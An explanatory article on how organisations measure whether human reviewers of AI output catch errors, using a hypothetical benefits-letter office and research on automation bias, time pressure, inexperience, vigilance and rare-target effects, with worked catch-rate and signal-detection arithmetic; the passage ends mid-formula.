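# How organisations test whether AI-assisted review still catches errors when staff are rushed, inexperienced or inattentive

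## What is an AI-assisted review control, and what would show that it works?

A review control is a step in which a person, an AI system or both must check work before it takes effect. Long before AI, offices required a second signature on a payment or had a senior colleague read a contract. Such checks matter more now that AI systems write letters, read scans and recommend decisions in large numbers and get some of them wrong. Many organisations respond to that risk by having a person check the system's output before it is used, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. An organisation can find out whether that person catches the errors only by testing.

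### Three common arrangements

In one arrangement, an AI drafts a document and a person approves it. For example, a hypothetical benefits office might send 10,000 letters a month to claimants. The AI writes each letter from the case file, and an officer reads it and either releases it or sends it back.

In another, an AI flags items and a person decides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital tool that analyses head scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the flags and images and makes the diagnosis.

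A person can also review with the help of an AI assistant. For example, a clerk checking expense claims reads each claim herself and asks the assistant whether the receipts add up or whether the travel policy allows a particular hotel.

The three arrangements direct the reviewer's attention differently. The officer sees every letter, but only after the software has determined its content. Doctors who work from flags may look only briefly at an unflagged scan, or not at all if the hospital has automated the sorting. The clerk can form her own view first, but the assistant may then lead her to abandon a correct one. In all three, the check comes before the letter, diagnosis or payment takes effect. A later check can help to repair the damage, but it is a different control from advance approval, even when a policy uses "human review" for both (commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles).

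### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it leaves out, when their own check would show the output to be wrong. Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security holes in software, defines errors of commission as following incorrect advice and errors of omission as missing a problem that the machine did not flag.

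Both errors can happen with a single letter. If the draft gives a repayment of £450 where the file has £540, and the officer approves it, that is an error of commission. If the draft leaves out the claimant's right to appeal, the officer may check every sentence and still release a defective letter, which is an error of omission. Omission is probably harder to guard against, because every sentence in the draft can be true. With the head scans, omission means missing a bleed that the software did not highlight and the doctor did not look for.

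Evidence for both forms predates current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by an international group of experts, cites studies from aviation and task monitoring in which users of conventional automation overlooked what the system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. It also cites evidence from AI decision support, including medical diagnosis, and adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. EU lawmakers also recognised the problem, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes the clause requiring providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it.

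Agreement with a wrong machine is not always bias, because some reviewers would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, accounts for this with a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. It counts "negative consultations", the cases in which people first judged correctly and then changed their answer to match an erroneous output. The measure is clean, but it requires a record of the first judgement. The clerk with the assistant could supply one, but the officer with the drafted letters could not, because nobody asks her to write her own letter before she sees the machine's. The measure also covers only errors of commission. For the letters office, it is therefore more practical to count how many errors get through.

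### Counting what gets through

Three measures do most of the work. The *catch rate* is the share of the errors reaching a reviewer that the reviewer finds and stops. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. An *escaped error* is an error that passes the review and takes effect. The number of escaped errors follows directly:

escaped errors = items × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

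Suppose that 3% of the office's 10,000 drafts contain a serious error, one to a letter, which makes 300 a month. Careful reviewers catch 80% of them and rushed reviewers 40%. (These rates are invented; the measured effects of haste come in the next section.)

- Careful review: 10,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.80) = 60 escaped errors
- Rushed review: 10,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.40) = 180 escaped errors

The catch rate has halved, but the number of escaped errors has tripled because the share missed has risen from 20% to 60%. Halving the catch rate multiplies escaped errors by more when the original rate was higher. An office whose reviewers caught 98% of errors would let 6 through. If haste halved its catch rate to 49%, it would let through 153.

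A manager watching overall accuracy could easily miss the change from careful to rushed review, because the share of letters free of serious error falls only from 99.4% to 98.2%. With no review at all, it would still be 97%. Officers may also rush only some of the letters, perhaps those they review on Friday afternoons. If they rush a quarter of the letters, and errors are spread evenly, 45 errors escape in that quarter, as many as in the other three quarters combined.

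The catch rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer can stop all 300 errors by rejecting every letter, including the 9,700 correct ones. A reviewer can also raise the catch rate by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at telling good letters from bad. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. Someone who steps in on weaker evidence will stop more errors but also more correct work. If the catch rate rises while the false alarm rate stays the same, the reviewer has become more discerning. If both rise, the reviewer may only have become more cautious.

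When most of the work is sound, false alarms can also outnumber the real errors caught. If the careful reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the 9,700 correct letters, they send back 485 correct letters along with the 240 that contain errors. About two thirds of the letters they send back therefore have nothing wrong with them.

The formula gives a misspelt name and a wrongly stopped payment the same weight if the office has classed both as serious. It also ignores mistakes that reviewers add when they "correct" a letter that was right. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies, so an office that lets reviewers edit as well as reject should count these mistakes separately.

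### What has to be true for a reviewer to catch an error

*Keeping an Eye on AI* came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields. It is a conceptual framework and reports no trial, so it can help an organisation identify where a review may fail, but not how often. It describes oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe, and distinguishes three ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy is the most demanding, because the person must intervene when outputs are wrong, leave the right ones alone, and ideally achieve better results with the AI than either would alone.

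The letters office depends on error detection. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires that the errors be detectable, that the overseers be able to identify them, and that the available interventions work.

Detectability concerns whether the reviewer can see the information needed to spot an error. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins, a UK public-sector practitioner with a background in risk and investigations, describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature although she had never certified them. The opposing lawyers found 39 discrepancies, but only after they had obtained an independent transcript for comparison. Rereading the filed document more carefully would not have revealed them. Similarly, an officer who cannot open the case file cannot detect a wrong repayment figure, however hard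 they concentrate.

Capability covers knowledge, training, attention and motivation. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs as one thing that undermines capability. Capability also includes the authority to disagree with the AI. The Mondaq commentary contrasts a reviewer who has the time and backing to disagree with one who is technically allowed to reject an output but is expected to clear several hundred items by the end of the day.

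A review control needs a working intervention to stop the errors that reviewers find, so the catch rate has to count only errors that are both found and stopped. Hopkins recounts that a Florida lawyer told an appeal court he had found invented legal authorities in an AI draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court nevertheless received the uncorrected draft.

Gaube and colleagues do not quantify the three conditions, but all three must hold for an error to be caught, so each one limits the catch rate. If a fifth of the serious errors in the letters show up only in a file that the officers cannot open, the officers can catch at most 80% of the serious errors. Training and extra time could help rushed officers get closer to that limit, but not exceed it.

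### Design, implementation and operation

Auditors faced a version of this problem long before AI, with the managers who review a company's accounts. They assess separately whether a control could work and whether it does work in practice. *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, clearly distinguishes three kinds of deficiency. A control is deficient in *design* if it would miss its objective even when everyone followed it. It is deficient in *implementation* if the design is sound but the organisation has not put it into place correctly. It is deficient in *operating effectiveness* if a well-designed control does not operate as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the competence or authority to do so effectively.

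GAO illustrates these with an agency's cost-estimating policy, which might omit a key step, not be communicated to the units that should apply it, or lack the trained staff to carry it out. In the letters office, a procedure that tells officers to check tone and spelling but not the amounts has a design fault. If the procedure tells officers to compare amounts with the case file, but the office never gave them access to the files, the fault is in implementation. If they have the instruction and the access but still approve letters after a ten-second glance, the fault is in operation. GAO notes that the levels depend on one another, so a control cannot operate effectively unless its design and implementation are sound.

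The evidence organisations usually have most of is a policy and a log with a name and time against every letter, but neither shows whether the review catches errors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, stated in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that verifying that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The guidance concerns financial reporting, but the same reasoning applies to AI-assisted review. A log entry shows only that someone's login was used to approve a letter, and the entry for a faulty letter looks the same whether the officer who released it was careful or rushed.

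A clean record of results does not show that a control works either, because the drafts may simply have been good that month. The alert warns auditors that they cannot infer that a control works merely because their other checks found no misstatements.

PCAOB's auditing standard, *AS 2201*, ranks tests by the strength of the evidence they produce, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. The 2013 alert gives an example of performing a control again. Branch controllers compare each month's expenses with the budget and the previous year, and look into large differences. The auditor selects some of those reviews, obtains the information the controllers used, repeats the analysis and checks whether the same problems emerge. Audit firms do not always do this. PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 of 309 audits (15%) the firm had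 too little evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls, and the alert lists poor testing of management reviews among the common failings.

Under AS 2201, a control can have some deviations and still be effective. An organisation therefore has to decide how many misses it will tolerate, and it needs a catch rate to do so.

The letters office cannot work out from its log what share of errors its officers catch. Suppose the log shows that officers stopped 120 faulty letters last month. Careful officers might have stopped 120 out of 150, letting 30 go out to claimants, or rushed officers might have stopped 120 out of 300, letting 180 go out. The count in the log would be the same. To tell the cases apart, the office has to find out how many errors there were, either by giving reviewers work whose errors it already knows or by having someone recheck the letters they let through.

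## How much do haste, inexperience and inattention reduce what reviewers catch?

Researchers have measured catch rates by giving people work with known errors and counting how many they find. The rates range from about 80% for a wrong digit in a table to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists who had just seen a wrong suggestion presented as an AI's. These experiments provide a good deal of evidence about inexperience and deference to the AI but less about haste, for which an office has to rely more on reasoning and its own tests.

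### Errors in plain sight

Reviewers can have everything they need to see an error and still leave much of it uncorrected. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. This mark was either too harsh, for work with four right answers that deserved an 8, or too lenient, for work with one right answer that deserved a 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to read that either a colleague or an AI had set the mark. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

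Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out. With the harsh mark, teachers were 1.38 points out on average if they thought a colleague had set it, and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with about 14% in the raw averages. With the lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers were 1.93 points out on average if they thought a colleague had set it, and 1.81 if they thought an AI had.

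So the teachers did somewhat worse with the AI label on one kind of error. More strikingly, under either label their marks were still out by roughly half or more of the original three points, even though they had the answer in front of them. Some may not have looked at the list properly. Others may have seen the mistake and compromised out of respect for whoever had marked first. The results don't show whether inattention or deference was the cause, and an office that sees a faulty letter go out usually can't tell either.

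These averages do not give a catch rate. An average of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark fully and half left it alone, or that everyone moved it halfway. The difference matters for the letters office, because a half-corrected repayment figure is still wrong.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the AI effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. That explanation looks weak because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague.

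What reviewers catch also depends heavily on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people on a crowdworking site to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, such as a firm's carbon emissions for 2020. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Each person judged ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

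People rejected 82% of the figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They rejected 31% of the figures whose errors could be found only by applying the rules for which emissions count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Lack of knowledge also produced false alarms. 79% of people rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate the emissions from bought electricity in two ways.

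A catch rate is therefore an average over different kinds of error, so it changes when their proportions change. Suppose that 200 of the letters office's 300 monthly errors are wrong digits and 100 are misapplied benefit rules. At Beck and colleagues' rates of 82% and 31%, the officers would catch 195 errors, or 65%. If the proportions were reversed, they would catch 144, or 48%, even if they were just as careful.

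### Effort, money and attitude

Rejecting an item usually takes more work than approving it. An officer who sends a letter back may have to explain why, or rewrite it herself. Beck and colleagues tested whether this extra work matters by asking half of their participants to type in a correction for each figure they rejected. The other half only had to mark the figure as incorrect.

The people who had to type rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors, as one would expect if people avoid work, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, though this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

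Whether this is harmful depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In the letters office, a false alarm takes a few minutes of an officer's time, while an escaped error may leave a claimant without money for rent. A rule that reduces false alarms but lets more errors escape would therefore be a bad one, even if overall accuracy stayed the same or improved. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the job, so that one group decides whether an item is wrong and another corrects it.

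Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, by finishing in the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. The prize may have been too small or too unlikely. Participants may also have been trying already but failed to understand the harder tables, in which case no bonus would have helped. The low catch rate for misapplied rules fits this second explanation.

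Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than the bonus did. About 1,200 of the participants had filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes a week earlier. Sceptics missed fewer errors than those with a favourable view of AI and raised more false alarms, but were more accurate overall. Their suspicion helped because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. In an office where 97% of the drafts are sound, the same suspicion would produce mostly false alarms, so this result is not a reason to recruit sceptics.

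General doubts about AI are not much of a safeguard. The Greek teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let an AI grade student work (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5), but they still stayed closer to its harsh marks than to a colleague's.

Beck and colleagues tested whether people become more careful after meeting a few errors. They made the first three figures all wrong for half of their participants and all right for the other half, and found no clear effect on how people treated the remaining seven. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that people valued an AI tool less after seeing it fail more often. They showed 577 US adults the tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures, and then let them bid for the chance to use it on a task worth $0.50. The average bid was $0.27 after one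 failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

The two results need not conflict, because deciding whether to pay for a tool is different from checking its work. They may also differ because Anthis and colleagues told people how often the tool had failed, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had to notice the early errors themselves. A reviewer who does not notice an AI's mistakes has no reason to trust it less. If this explanation is right, an officer who has let faulty drafts through for a year may sincerely report that the system is rarely wrong.

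### When checking makes people more confident

Reviewers can pay close attention for a long time and still agree with a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers far more time than most offices could. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read a response from an early version of GPT-4, knowing that such responses were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

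When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after reading the response and, on average, more confident still after researching it. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so the research had some value.

The participants' accounts suggest why. Many had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and treated this as confirmation. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Finding no objection would be real evidence if an expert had looked, but a layperson with 20 minutes might well find nothing against a wrong answer about surgery, so it should not have counted for much. An officer who skims a case file for anything that contradicts the letter, finds nothing, and approves the letter is in a similar position.

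A participant who accepted every response would have got 36 of the 48 questions right. The actual participants averaged between 35 and 36, after about 16 hours of research each. For each wrong answer they caught, they also rejected about one right answer, so the checking produced no net gain.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research into its response. These participants did no better than the others. Subject experts later looked at the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

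Showing people arguments for both answers did not help them outscore the AI either. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues let participants question the AI freely. The AI alone scored 75%, and people using it scored 69%. A group that also read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the AI alone.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

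Recchia and colleagues' participants drifted towards wrong answers despite one natural remedy, which was to commit to their own answer to every question before they saw the machine's.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used the same order in a much faster task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They answered, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues focused on the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to tell whose aircraft it was. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, they estimated that members of the public switched to the AI's answer in 18% of the cases where its advice was wrong, compared with 8% for cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

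Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so committing to a view beforehand may reduce deference by an amount that neither measured. The results do show that it doesn't eliminate deference.

The remedy also depends on the person's first view being reliable enough to be worth keeping. In untimed practice rounds, the members of the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, close to the 50% expected from chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their answer, and switching to the advice of a supposedly tested system may be reasonable. Recchia and colleagues' participants were in much the same position with questions about surgery.

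For the letters office, a full first view would require each officer to work out the whole decision before opening the draft, which would take up most of the time the AI saves. A quicker version might cover only the riskiest item. The officer would type in the repayment figure from the case file before the system showed her the draft. She would then have a definite figure to compare with the draft, but this would not help her catch errors elsewhere in the letter.

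### Inexperience

The clearest measurement here of how experience affects reviewers comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. They saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

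| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists scored within three percentage points of each other when the AI's suggestions were correct, but the most experienced did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong. To find out which staff can catch errors, a hospital whose AI is usually right would have to look at the cases where the AI was wrong, because everyday cases would hardly show the difference.

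Experience still left a large gap. Even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more often than a right one when the suggestion misled them. (They may have rejected the bad suggestion somewhat more often than 45.5% of the time, because a radiologist could turn it down and then choose another wrong category.)

Later work on skin conditions suggests something similar. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians did not show this pattern, probably because people who already know what a condition looks like are less easily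 swayed by a fluent explanation.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that knowledge helped in a simple way in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues: many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted a chatbot's answers to the others. This could explain why people working with the chatbot did better on hard factual questions than either the people or the chatbot alone, a result that had looked like evidence that people can question an AI and tell its good answers from its bad ones. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, they found that people tended to do worse on the questions where they talked to the chatbot longer, and best where they did not consult it at all.

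With this strategy, as with the radiologists, a small difference in overall accuracy can hide a large difference in errors caught. Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time, that its errors are spread evenly across cases, and that officers defer to it when they don't know the answer. An experienced officer who knows the answer in 60% of cases gets 60% + (40% × 0.75) = 90% right. A newcomer who knows the answer in 20% of cases gets 20% + (80% × 0.75) = 80% right. Both are more accurate than the AI alone, but the experienced officer catches 60% of its errors and the newcomer catches only 20%.

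The West Point cadets, who are often the sort of people one would want in this role, did better than the public. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also been to university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are lower than the 8% and 18% given earlier because they include trials where the AI was right and nobody could be misled. On either measure, the cadets' rate was less than half the public's.

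The cadets also made better use of what they were told about the adviser, which Kahn and colleagues described as either extensively tested or still being tested. Across AI and human advisers, the cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases with the first description and 4.6% with the second. The public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases respectively, which suggests they ignored the description.

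The groups differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap between them to military training. The cadets were already much better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice compared with the public's 52%. They knew more about AI, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public. They took part in 2025, while the public sample dates from 2022 and covers nine countries. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences, but a score from five practice rounds is a crude measure of skill. The cadets were also students, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of years on the job.

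Goulas and colleagues found that the effect of the AI label on the Greek teachers did not vary significantly with teaching experience. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the estimates overlap too much to support a firm conclusion about these groups. The finding on experience is easier to reconcile with the mammography experiment if experience helps mainly by supplying knowledge. The radiologists had to judge the scans themselves, whereas the teachers all had a list of the right answers. If this explanation is correct, a new officer would be most likely to miss errors in letters that depend on a rule she has not learned, and would be not much worse than her colleagues at spotting a figure that differs from the file.

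### Haste

To isolate the effect of haste, a study would need to give some reviewers less time than others and keep everything else the same. Beck and colleagues, Goulas and colleagues, and Recchia and colleagues did not do this. Kahn and colleagues used two time limits, but they also varied how much of the aircraft was visible and did not report the effect of time separately.

Two older papers point to a harmful effect from time pressure and mental workload. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues, which found that people anchor more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that automation bias gets worse as mental workload rises. Both findings fit the idea that people accept suggestions when they lack the time or mental capacity to think them through.

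Beck and colleagues also recorded how long their participants took. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. But when the researchers grouped people by time and adjusted for other characteristics, the slower ones caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also raised more false alarms. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious people. In that case, forcing the quick ones to slow down would not have had the same effect.

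Time spent on a single item was an even worse guide to whether people had judged it correctly. They spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they got right and on those they got wrong, so a manager could not have used these times to find the missed errors. Very short times are still a warning sign, because nobody can compare a letter with a case file in five seconds.

That last point allows a rough calculation without an experiment. Suppose an officer needs four minutes to compare a letter with its file, and her caseload leaves her two. She can properly check at most half of her letters, however conscientious she is. If she catches 80% of the errors in those and approves the others unread, her overall catch rate is 40%, which happens to match the invented rate for rushed officers. If she instead skims every letter for two minutes, she might catch most of the wrong names but few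 of the misapplied rules, and her overall catch rate could be above or below 40%.

Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, fatigue and lack of time could make teachers rely more on an AI or trust their own judgement instead. Greater reliance seems more likely for an officer with a queue of drafts, because approving is the quicker option. That might not hold where a reviewer can reject an item with one click and leave someone else to deal with it.

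Giving reviewers more time will not always restore the share of errors they catch. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study had 20 minutes for each question and still did no better than if they had simply accepted the AI's answers. Extra time should help most with errors that an officer knows how to find but does not have time to look for. An officer who does not know the relevant rule may just spend longer before approving the letter.

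### Reviewers who trust the AI too little

Some experiments find that reviewers rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, report that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. Agreement between two opinions based on the same scan is weaker evidence than agreement between opinions based on separate sources.

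This can be consistent with the mammography experiment, where radiologists often followed bad suggestions. A person can give an AI too little weight across a set of cases and still follow it when it is wrong, as we would expect of somebody who cannot tell which suggestions are wrong. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which probably raised their trust.

Kahn and colleagues report a similar mixture. Both of their groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates the distrust, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer. Judging by the number of trials, the rejections seem to include people who had already given the answer the AI recommended.

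The relative skill of reviewer and AI may explain some of the disagreement. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together typically beat either alone. When the AI was better, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone, which means reviewers overruled correct AI answers more often than they fixed wrong ones.

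An office can therefore catch most faulty drafts and still make its letters worse overall. Suppose officers catch 240 of the 300 faulty drafts but also change 5% of the 9,700 sound ones, and half of those changes introduce a serious mistake. That adds about 243 bad letters to the 60 they missed, for a total of 303, compared with 300 if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

### What carries over to paid work

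The catch rates in these experiments probably do not carry over directly to the letters office, partly because the tasks contained so many errors. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong in Beck and colleagues' experiment, about half of the advice was wrong in Kahn and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of Recchia and colleagues' questions. In the letters office, 3% of drafts contain a serious error, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

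The task was also shorter than an officer's work, which involves reading drafts all day, for months, with a queue waiting. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study checked ten tables at roughly a minute each, and the researchers note that typing corrections might be a greater burden over a longer task.

Other differences favour the office. Its staff know the benefit rules better than crowdworkers know carbon accounting. They can learn which kinds of letter the AI tends to get wrong, if somebody tells them about the errors they miss. They may also have to answer for a bad decision, unlike participants in an online experiment. The teachers and radiologists were closer to their ordinary work than the other participants, but they too judged prepared cases with no pupil or patient waiting for the result.

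Comparisons within an experiment are more useful than the rates themselves. It seems safe to expect that officers will catch more wrong digits than misapplied rules, and that newcomers will struggle most when the file does not make an error in the draft obvious. The size of these differences is harder to predict. If inexperienced officers did as badly with 300 faulty letters as the inexperienced radiologists did with misleading suggestions, about 240 errors would escape. About 164 would escape at the rate for very experienced radiologists, and 54 at the crowdworkers' rate for confused digits. An office that took its estimate from the wrong experiment could be wrong by a factor of more than four.

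## Why do reviewers miss more when errors are rare?

Psychologists have studied for decades how people search for things that rarely appear, first during long periods of keeping watch and later in pictures that stay in view.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

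In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's test, in which people watched a pointer move round a blank white face, one step every second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements. People who watched for two hours without a break missed more skips after the first half hour, but those who had a 30-minute break at that point recovered fully.

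According to the National Academies, detection drops by about 10% over the first half hour, then declines more slowly. In later studies of this *vigilance decrement*, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

Asking people to be vigilant did not help much. Mackworth told one group to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference. A telephone message urging people to try harder sharply improved their performance, but Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class the call as an interruption, like a rest break.

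The clock test's results may not apply to the letters office, because a skipped step is gone in a second while a letter stays on the screen. Klein and Feltmate note that the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in a 1971 review of the field that detection does not decline over time when the signal stays in view. An officer in her third hour may therefore spot errors as well as ever in the letters she reads, and the greater danger is probably that she stops reading them properly.

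### Rare targets

People can miss a target even when it stays in view. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered pictures, similar to luggage X-rays, for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have found it many times since. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) collected 62 comparisons between rare and common targets from 29 publications. It cites earlier work in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers changed only how often targets appeared.

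How often each type of error occurs may matter, as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to see. Still, an office with a 3% error rate probably has some types of error that each officer sees only a few times a year.

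The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Much less is known about rare errors when an AI is helping. The closest experiment here is *The message matters*, a 2024 study of software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. Cancers were rare in the search task, and changing the software's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected them. This suggests that a test should present the AI's advice exactly as staff will see it. However, searching scans is a different task from checking an AI-written letter.

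Whether the effect also occurs with letters may depend on what officers learn about their past decisions. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards, blood cells and face matching in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report the rare category.

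Letters officers get uneven feedback on their mistakes. If an officer sends back a correct letter, a colleague may complain the same afternoon, but an error the officer misses may come to light months later or never. I expect this to make officers more reluctant to send letters back.

### Ability and readiness to object

An officer can miss errors because she cannot tell good letters from bad, or because she is reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It treats her level of suspicion about each letter as a number. Correct letters sometimes look odd and faulty ones sometimes look fine, so the number varies within each group.

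Let suspicion follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1, and let it average 0 for correct letters and 2 for faulty ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"). It measures her ability to tell the letters apart, and here it is 2. She objects whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold, which researchers call the *criterion*. A low threshold means that she objects readily. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its average, then:

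catch rate = Φ(d′ − threshold)

false alarm rate = Φ(−threshold)

With a threshold of 1, the reviewer catches 84% of the errors and wrongly rejects 16% of the correct letters. If she raises the threshold to 2, she catches 50% and wrongly rejects 2%, even though her ability has not changed.

When faulty letters are rare, a reviewer has a reason to raise her threshold for objecting. At the lower threshold, an office with 300 faulty letters and 9,700 correct ones would get 252 justified objections and 1,539 mistaken ones, so about six in seven objections would be wrong. If half of the letters were faulty, only about one in six would be wrong. A reviewer who keeps finding that her objections were mistaken will probably want stronger evidence before she objects again.

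The higher threshold results in 1,318 fewer false alarms on correct letters but 102 more missed errors. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does less than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to sort out, the break-even point for a missed error is a little over two hours, and a wrongly stopped payment could easily take longer than that to fix.

An officer who just wants to be right as often as possible would go further still. The threshold that gives the fewest mistakes in total is:

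d′/2 + ln(correct letters ÷ faulty letters)/d′

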